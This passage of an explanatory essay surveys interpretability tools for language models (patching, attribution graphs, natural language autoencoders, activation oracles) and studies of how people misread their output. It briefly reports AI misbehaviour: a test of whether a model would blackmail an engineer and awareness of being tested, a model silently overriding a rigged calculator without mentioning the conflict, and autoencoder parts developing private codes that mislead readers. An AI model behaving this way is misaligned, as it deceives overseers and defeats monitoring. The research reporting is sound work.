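The result depends on how the researcher sets up the experiment, as Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed in 2024. Some researchers corrupt the first prompt with random noise instead of swapping a word, and the two methods can point to different parts of the network. The result also depends on how the researcher measures the effect. Suppose d is 4 on the Dallas prompt, −4 on the Oakland prompt and −2 after a patch. The effect is 2/8, or 25%. If the researcher uses the probability of "Austin" instead, and there are only two possible answers, the three values are 98.2%, 1.8% and 11.9%, and the effect of the same patch is about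 10%. A researcher who keeps everything above 20% would therefore include this component in the circuit when using d but not when using the probability.

Patching can also miss components that matter. When a researcher disables one component, later ones sometimes compensate, which is called the hydra effect. The disabled component then looks unimportant, even though the model normally uses it.

### A patch that creates its own evidence

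Researchers often patch a single direction, because a whole activation contains much that is irrelevant to their question. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that patching a direction can make it look as though the model uses that direction when it doesn't, which they called an interpretability illusion.

An invented network shows the mechanism. Its input X is −1 or 1. Units A and C both copy X, unit B is always 0, and the output is C + 2B. Only C passes X to the output, because A isn't part of the output and B never changes. Suppose someone patches the direction halfway between A and B from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = −1.

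| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = −1, no patch | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| X = 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = −1, direction between A and B patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| X = −1, A and B both copied whole | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The patch pushes B to 1, a value B never takes on a real input, and the run then gives exactly the output for X = 1. This makes it seem that the network stores X in this direction and uses it. Copying A and B whole has no effect, which shows that this interpretation is wrong.

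Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions. They also attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The exchange did not settle how often a successful patch in a real model works like the one in the table. Whichever side is right, a user of a patching package can do the whole-component check, which takes only one more run.

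### Circuits that change and circuits that compete

Researchers have automated the search for circuits because patching every part of a large model by hand would take too long. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of EAP-IG, a leading automated method, by drawing new inputs, paraphrasing the prompts, changing the settings and adding noise. The resulting circuits varied a great deal. Someone who runs such a method once gets a single circuit diagram, with no sign that paraphrasing the prompts would have produced a different one.

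*The search can also find more than one explanation.* In the network with two interchangeable nodes described earlier, either node alone passed the standard test. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of small networks have found many incompatible explanations of one behavior, and explanations even for random networks. The same is true of causal abstraction, in which a researcher tries to match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Other work from 2025 found that circuits often fail to carry over to new inputs.

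These results come partly from toy models, where a researcher can check every candidate. Large models probably have more redundant pathways, so ties should be at least as common there, but nobody can list all the candidates to count the ties.

### Graphs of a replacement model

An attribution graph avoids the need to patch every location, but its arrows describe a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the feed-forward blocks. The transcoder is a network that uses sparse features to predict what those blocks would output.

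The imitation is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The software therefore adds a correction for each prompt. Let m be the real output of a block at one token and m̂ the transcoder's version. The software computes the error term

e = m − m̂

and adds it back as a fixed quantity. On that prompt, the corrected model then gives exactly the original output. Each error term appears in the graph as a node with arrows going out and none coming in, because the method can't trace what produced it.

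A graph therefore always ends at the model's real answer, whether its features account for most of the computation or very little. Gaps also compound from step to step. Suppose that at every step 70% of the influence on a node comes from features and 30% from error nodes. Over three steps, a reader can trace only 0.7³, or about 34%, of the influence on the answer through features. The rest comes from error nodes.

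The standard example of a successful graph is the Dallas question. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 this question, and the graph contained a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the graph as a hypothesis that only became a finding through this intervention.

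They also point out that builders judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, so a transcoder that produced the same outputs by a different mechanism would pass too. The intervention is a better test because the researchers measured its effect in the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. But the features they changed still came from the transcoder.

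This check took human effort for each prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A packaged tool will still draw a graph with labeled nodes for the other three quarters.

### Training one model to describe another

Activation-to-text tools describe activations in words instead of diagrams. One that soon became popular is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in its prompt where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those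 passages and returns a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation.

Training makes the guess as close as possible by reducing the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and earns a higher reward for those that lead to better guesses. The researchers summarize the result as the fraction of variance explained:

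FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A system that always predicted the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text turned to garble while the FVE rose. The researchers now prepare both copies with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which bring the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from the style of those summaries. The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

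The verbalizer thus learns to write like a commentator on a model's thoughts before training rewards it for accuracy. Opus 4.5 had also read the whole text, and its instructions encouraged it to quote specific examples. The verbalizer has only one activation, which may not contain the details this style calls for, and that is probably one reason it invents them.

### Good reconstruction and false sentences

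Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. Those explanations could still contain many false sentences, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to find the right vector. A false description can provide that information if no other vector fits it better. Šekrst and Geld make this distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it.

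*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether the reconstructor of one publicly released NLA can match an explanation to its conversation and, separately, whether it can detect a single false claim. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor compared the NLA's own explanation with eight explanations from other conversations, and it ranked the right one higher in all 320 comparisons. When the rival explanations differed from the original by one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

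The second result is compatible with guessing. It comes from 35 cases with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%. The test was easy in that the reconstructor compared each text with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But it may have been unfair, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original explanation was true, and these explanations often contain made-up claims. When the disputed claim was already false, the judge had no reason to prefer either version.

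Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. He worked with a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and a similarity score, r̃, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a claim c in an explanation z, he changed only that claim to a false alternative and recorded the drop:

Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c changed)

A claim counted as grounded if the drop exceeded a threshold. The explanations reconstructed well, with an average r̃ of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims (about 32) were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at the loosest threshold and 1.6% at the strictest. The score held up when the explanations were paraphrased but collapsed when their content words were masked, so it depended mostly on the general subject matter.

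The 2% is a lower bound, as Dingeto says, because the reconstruction test is insensitive. In a related control, he knew the activation contained a topic but could recover it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%.

The result means that training put almost no pressure on the verbalizer to get an ungrounded claim right, though the claim may still be true. The missing details may not have been available to the verbalizer anyway. A probe trained on the same activations recovered specific facts about 6% of the time above chance, compared with 18% for the general subject, although the model's own output layer could make some use of the specifics.

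Dingeto also ran tests in small artificial worlds where he knew every correct answer. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor find the right vector. A separately trained reconstructor did not rely on most of the coded wording. Such codes would seriously mislead readers, because the words would no longer mean what they appear to mean.

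Nobody seems to have found hidden codes in the explanations of a full-sized natural language autoencoder (NLA) so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï got a similar result on the NLA he tested. For now, the practical concern is false details in the explanations.

### How much the tools invent

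Anthropic's researchers checked their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 by extracting factual claims from its explanations of ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the text supported each claim. They describe the rate of false claims as substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training. Broad claims about the theme were supported more often than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's explanation included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text, which makes them harder to spot without rereading the text.

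The researchers looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. True claims also tended to recur in the explanations of neighboring tokens. This recurrence is helpful but not independent evidence, because neighboring activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a systematic error could recur too.

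All of these tests concern claims about the text, which a user can check by reading it. There is no comparable check for a claim such as "the model suspects a trick".

An obvious remedy is to reward accuracy during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Bazzani was in Anthropic's fellowship program and Mossing works at the company. After the usual 500 training steps, they added 50 in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it could refute. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the only clear loss was some sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which made them less likely to be false but also less useful.

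More ordinary training did not reliably help either. Scores on all the researchers' tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs became worse at revealing how the model solved math problems and when a passage of prose was written, even though their reconstructions kept improving. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction score would therefore not have chosen the best one for these two tasks.

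### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is taking a test. LatentQA, described earlier, works the same way. Activation oracles came later and add a training stage in which the tool learns to reproduce nearby text from an activation.

Zhao, He and colleagues compared several of these tools in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), using texts of up to 64 tokens. For each text they asked one question about its gist and one about a detail, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. They included their own tool, AVPO, which rebuilds the text from the activation and then passes it to a separate model that answers the question. The table gives results for two models. Each tool was built on the same model that it reads.

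| Tool | Gist, Llama 8B | Detail, Llama 8B | Questions answered, Llama 8B | Gist, Mistral 24B | Detail, Mistral 24B | Questions answered, Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 | 99.9% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 100% |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 100% |
| AVPO | 0.59 | 0.62 | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 92.8% |

The activation oracle answered almost every question and earned less than half the marks on Llama. Because it so rarely declined to answer, a user could not identify the activations it read badly by looking for declined questions. When an answer is wrong, the user also can't tell whether the activation lacked the information or the tool failed to retrieve it. Zhao and colleagues designed AVPO partly to separate these two causes.

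The comparison by AVPO's developers somewhat favors their own tool, because the model that graded the answers also supplied the rewards in AVPO's training. In the versions shown here, 28% of AVPO's texts for Llama and 56% of those for Mistral consisted largely of repeated phrases, though this flaw is at least easy to notice.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simply rewording the questions changed their scores by as much as 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. The researchers find these errors harder to interpret than an NLA's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the wording of the question. They acknowledge that their training recipe was minimal, and a better one might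 reduce the problem.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is one of several lens methods that read activations in the middle of a model. The oldest, the logit lens, takes an activation from an early layer and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for output words. This treats the layers in between as if they did nothing. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

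A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. A lens based on it can estimate what the remaining layers would do with an activation. Barez and colleagues describe the method as decoding "computational dispositions", roughly what the model tends to do with its present state.

Slopes are reliable only for small changes. If a later unit outputs 0 until its input passes 1, its slope at an input of 0.9 is zero, so a lens that uses this slope would show no effect, although a slightly stronger input would have had one. Averaging slopes over many texts reduces such errors but may make the lens less accurate for the particular text being studied. A lens of this kind can't make up a story the way an NLA or an oracle can, because it contains no model that writes sentences. But the user still has to work out what the words imply, and may invent an explanation in doing so.

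### Why prose is hard to doubt

The dashboard for a mislabeled feature includes text snippets that contradict the label. For example, someone reading the snippets for a feature labeled "references to coffee" will eventually find one that mentions a coffin. An NLA gives only its conclusion, without snippets to check it against, and the conclusion has the same form whether or not the activation supports it.

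Details make a wrong description more convincing, just as a witness who remembers the date and host of a ceremony seems more reliable than one who remembers only that it took place. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the true text concerns the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. One tool might report that "an award ceremony was held", while another gives a wrong date or host. The first report is correct, but many readers would find the second more convincing. This argument is based on how the tools write, not on measurements of how people react.

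Public descriptions encourage people to confuse these tools' explanations with a model's actual thoughts. Neuronpedia introduced its NLA tool as a way to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English", and Šekrst and Geld found similar wording in press coverage. They worry that a regulator might treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence.

An NLA's failure to flag a problem is weak evidence that there is none. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, and users read a sample instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long in a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer. The NLA flagged awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it openly. Sampling was part of the cause, because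 the mention took up only a small part of each response. But the explanations didn't refer to it even at tokens right next to the mention.

### Findings that other methods confirmed

The best evidence for these tools comes from cases with a known answer, such as models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took natural language autoencoders (NLAs) built for four ordinary models and ran them unchanged on twelve versions trained this way. The NLAs named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied NLAs to the difference between the activations of the altered and original models, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

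These results help test the common objection that an activation-to-text tool may only be rewriting the text in front of the model, because the secret word never appears in that text. A tool might still guess "moon" from hints about the night sky. But Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations named the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else, before that reply had given any hints.

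Bazzani and Mossing also tested NLAs on facts that Qwen3-8B seemed unable to report, such as the native language of an essay's writer. With nearly every wording of the question, Qwen answered better from NLA explanations of the essay than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. A user with access to a better model might not need the NLA for this kind of question.

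Researchers have confirmed some explanations by steering the model. At the end of the first line of a couplet, an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time. In another test, they edited an explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and similar steering changed how often the model gave an odd number.

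The second experiment supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing the instructions, or a leaning toward one answer, would respond to the steering in the same way. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

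In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that figure. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed the tool's result. The graph corroborates the explanations, although both methods use the same activations and both make errors.

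The strongest case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA explanations referred to the language of the reply well before the model wrote in it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne.

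From this, the researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the data and found examples that fit. The NLA had only led them to suspect that the model took the user for a foreigner. The researchers themselves worked out what could have taught it that, and they could check their guess by reading the training files.

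## Studies of how people read tool output and keep or lose the skill to check it

The Anthropic researchers who traced the stray Russian replies knew what they could and couldn't conclude from the NLA's explanations and how to find independent evidence. Users of a packaged tool may lack one or both of these abilities. Researchers have studied both, mostly with older tools that explain predictions without looking inside a language model.

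### Data scientists and two popular packages

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used two free packages that explain predictions made from tables of data. InterpretML builds a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input, so the package can plot each effect as a curve. SHAP takes a trained model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Both give each input a score in log-odds. A score of +1 raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 90% chance only to 96%, so anyone who takes the scores for probabilities will misread them.

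The team interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met at work, then built six such problems into an exercise. Eleven other data scientists each received a notebook with 1994 US census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, one of the two packages, and a printed tutorial. They answered questions about the data and the model using the package's charts.

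| Problem | How the researchers put it into the exercise | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now | 10 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements on the strength of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Missing values filled in badly | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| The same information twice | Included education in two forms | 3 |
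| Arbitrary categories | Sorted working hours into a few uneven groups | 3 |
| One category under several names | Split federal employees among three labels | 1 |

On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems. They did best when the question raised the problem. In the last four rows, the question directed them to the right chart but did not mention that anything was odd, and they noticed in only 11 of 44 cases. These counts are generous, because the researchers accepted any mention of confusion or a need for more testing. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

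Participants over-trusted the tools in several ways. One saw that being 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age, couldn't think why, and decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The test and the chart agreed because both used the doctored ages. Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available. Two under-trusted their package and made little use of it, one of them because it was never clear how the scores were calculated.

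Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and packages. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds leaned toward deploying it.

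When the researchers asked what the score axis on each chart represented, only 2% to 6% of respondents described it accurately, depending on the chart. About half misunderstood it completely, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Most of the others repeated the axis title or gave a partial answer. This is a harsh test, and some respondents, who each received a $20 gift card, may have typed as little as they could. People can also pick out the most important input from a chart without being able to define its units. But someone who mistakes a score for a prediction will eventually draw a wrong conclusion from it.

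People who had used machine learning for longer were somewhat better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model. They also had less confidence in the explanations and in the model, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

Kaur's participants had the package and a tutorial in front of them, but inside a company the output often reaches people who have neither. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and distinguished people who build models, people who look for faults in them and people who use the results. Interpretability work in these companies served partly to build trust between colleagues. A manager who sees a SHAP chart on a slide is therefore judging the colleague who presents it as much as the chart,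 and is even less likely than Kaur's participants to notice the spike at 38.

### What an explanation leaves out

Kaur's charts accurately showed a model trained on bad data. An explanation can also match a model's behavior almost perfectly while hiding the fact that would change a reader's mind. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that decided which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They built it to use race and gender, which all 47 law students in their study had ranked as the inputs it should most avoid.

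The researchers then wrote explanations in the form of if-then rules. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which its rules give the same answer as the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender? | Mentions past jail terms and missed court dates? | Would trust the model |
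|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of input | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the acceptable inputs | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race, rules that never mention race can imitate a model that uses it. Lakkaraju and Bastani show this with an extreme case. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model answers 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation answers 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation has perfect fidelity but uses the wrong input. The two interchangeable nodes posed the same problem, but here one of the two candidates is illegal or offensive to use and the other isn't.

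With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but a gap between one in ten and seven or more in ten is too wide to be due to chance. The researchers set out to mislead, while the makers of interpretability packages presumably don't. Still, a package that searches for the best-fitting explanation could happen to return the one that looks acceptable, and its user would have no reason to look for another.

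People also draw conclusions that a correct explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw correct explanations of simple models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement, but not the other, which only sounded relevant. For instance, one chart showed how the prediction changed as BMI and glucose varied, and the statement claimed that these were the two most influential measurements, although the researchers had picked them at random.

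| Type of explanation | Judged correctly what it showed | Recognized what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of the prediction as two inputs vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of each input's overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39%, and the other three figures in the last column follow approximately from their regression coefficients. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than guessing on three of the four types. They tended to pick an answer when the right response was that there wasn't one.

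The two explanations that people found easiest also have the two lowest figures in the last column, and the researchers conclude that easy explanations are more prone to misreading. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Only the explanations about the smallest change differed clearly from the rest, and the gap between the two charts and the raw model could be due to chance. Each type also had its own trick statement, and some may have been harder than others. The evidence that people miss the limits of every type is much stronger.

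People who correctly judged what an explanation showed were more confident in their answers than those who got it wrong, and Kaur and colleagues found the same for reading charts. The pattern reversed when a statement went beyond what the explanation showed. For the importance chart and the raw model, people who accepted such a statement were more confident than those who recognized that it was unsupported. A manager who relied on the reviewer who seemed most certain would do badly with this kind of mistake.

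Even a reader who fully understands the snippets on a feature dashboard may wrongly assume that the model uses the feature, or that the feature fires on every similar text.

### Tools that look inside the model

Kaur, Lakkaraju and Xuan all worked with models that make predictions from tables. The few published studies of people using SAE dashboards are small and mostly involve specialists. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) had five PhD students, all familiar with SAEs, try a dashboard for a model that sorts news articles by topic. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring a set of 6,144 features and then gave feedback in an interview.

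The students liked the tool, but several wanted to see whole articles instead of snippets. Some features seemed to go with high error rates, and without the full text the students couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the dataset had the wrong topic for the article. A feature's activation also depends on earlier words that the snippet may omit, so a student who pasted a snippet into the test box could get a different result from the one on the page. Some features didn't behave as expected on test sentences at all. The students found these problems because they tried to reproduce what they saw. The interviews don't show how often they read a feature correctly, and because all five were specialists, they don't show how an engineer who has just installed the package would read one.

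Checking features properly is also slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants looked at five images that strongly activated an SAE feature, worked out what the feature responded to, and then predicted its strength on 16 patches in each of ten more images. The study tested only two simple features, tree branches and bodies of water, because those took participants 25 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would need about 3,400 hours to check a dictionary of 16,384 features. A lighter check would be faster, but the time required helps explain why people copy labels.

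Only one of the studies tested non-specialists on methods that read a language model's activations, and it did not use SAEs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a website for two methods described earlier, the logit lens and activation patching. A user can drag an activation from one prompt's grid onto another and watch the model's answer change from Rome to Paris. The researchers randomly assigned people without AI training to this site or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how language models work. The analysis included the 61 people who remained.

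On a 13-question test of how language models generate text, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The difference of 1.22 has a 95% interval from 2.78 in favor of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favor of PatchLens, so the comparison is inconclusive. The two groups rated their own understanding almost equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5 respectively. The PatchLens group's self-ratings were higher than its scores on six of the nine topics, compared with one for the Transformer Explainer group. The researchers describe this pattern but did not test it. They had to convert the five-point ratings into percentages to compare them with the scores, which makes small gaps hard to interpret.

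The study measured what people learned about language models in general, not whether they read a particular grid correctly. An earlier workshop by the same team comes closer to that question. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on a small Llama model, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but they couldn't tell whether it would hold for other prompts. When the researchers asked what they thought of the technique, several students declined to give a view or said they trusted it because of their conversations with the facilitators. People who use a website on their own have no facilitator to talk to.

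Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other kinds of explanation, such as saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. No published study appears to have measured how often non-specialists misread an SAE dashboard, a probe's score or an NLA's explanation. The error rates from Kaur and Xuan are the best guide available, but only a guide. An SAE label is in plain English, so log-odds won't confuse users, but they may find the label easier to read and therefore read too much into it.

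### Why automation can wear away the skill to check

Errors in reading tool output matter less if someone nearby can catch them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such people may become harder to find. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers had automated most of the work, leaving operators with the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate and the job of noticing when the automation failed.

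The operator's two remaining duties, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, undermine each other. While the automation works, the operator has little to do except watch, and people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Meanwhile, the operator's manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use. A fault is an unusual case that needs more skill than everyday running, and a formerly experienced operator may have to handle it as a beginner would. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, in which people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her remedies included simulators and a short period of manual control in every shift.

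The same thing could happen with feature labels. Suppose a researcher looks at 100 features a week. If she writes every label herself, she practices 100 times at noticing, for example, that a pattern concerns the letters "buff" and not protection. If she reads ready-made labels and investigates only the ones that look wrong, she practices at most four times, assuming 4% are plainly false, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample of 50. She practices even less if some of the false labels look plausible.

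The best-known measurement of such skill loss comes from doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors there still performed some examinations without the software, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before it arrived. In all, 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 examinations. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the software was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the unassisted examinations afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

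The comparison wasn't randomized, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The result also doesn't show whether doctors lost an ability or got used to a prompt and looked less carefully without it. The outcome for patients is the same either way, but doctors who had only got used to the prompt could recover quickly.

Another worry is that people who start with an assistant never acquire the skill to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library that was new to them, through small tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without help, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the tasks about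 two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The unassisted group ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them.

Scores varied widely among people who used the assistant. Those who handed the task over to it tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it scored 65% or more. These subgroups were tiny, and the programmers who asked questions may already have been better learners. The quiz came right after the tasks, so we don't know whether the unassisted group kept its advantage.

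Bainbridge's mechanism requires only that people stop practicing and that faults are rare and hard to see, and both are true of auto-generated labels. But the comparison fits poorly on measuring lost skill. The Polish researchers could detect a decline because a pathologist can confirm that a growth is an adenoma and a hospital can track a doctor's detection rate from month to month. An interpretability team has no such measure, so nobody would find out if its members became worse at catching false labels.

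Interpretability researchers may also have less skill to lose than the endoscopists did. The endoscopists had each performed thousands of examinations, but few people have labeled thousands of features, and the three researchers who judged features with DECODE agreed only moderately with the reference set. Most users of Neuronpedia never had the skill, which makes them more like Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Methods also change so fast that practice at reading one type of dashboard may be no use in three years. Some habits would stay useful longer, such as comparing a result with a null model, writing test sentences that ought to break a label, and asking what data a check shares with the result being checked. The participant who ran a test on the doctored ages would have needed this last habit. Nobody appears to have measured whether interpretability researchers keep these habits after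 they adopt packaged tools.

### Experts, spare time and better design

Defenders of packaged tools can point out that specialists also misread output. In Kaur's survey, a respondent with four years of machine learning experience saw no red flags in the scrambled charts, while another with two months' experience was worried by the spike in income around the late thirties. The DECODE expert who let the explainers' phrases steer the reading of the snippets was an interpretability researcher. If specialists fail too, keeping non-specialists away from the tools won't solve the problem. Experience did improve accuracy on average, though, and specialists usually have some way to discover their mistakes.

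Another reply is that a package handles the tedious work and leaves people more time to check. Lincroft and colleagues found some support for this. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens users also reported somewhat less mental effort. But PatchLens does nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already on the screen, so part of the difference comes from how each site starts. Many of the new prompts also copied the tutorial's patterns with different words. The programmers with an AI assistant saved a couple of minutes but learned less. Easier tools give people the opportunity to check, and how people use it seems to depend on what the tool requires them to do.

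Design is therefore the most promising response, and the studies offer a few clues about what works. Kaur's respondents read GAM charts more accurately than SHAP charts, with more confidence and less effort, so the choice of display matters even when the subject is the same. Warnings seem weak, since Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student beforehand that the explanations reflected correlations, not causes, and most of those who saw an explanation without race or gender still trusted the model. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little, but clearly not enough.

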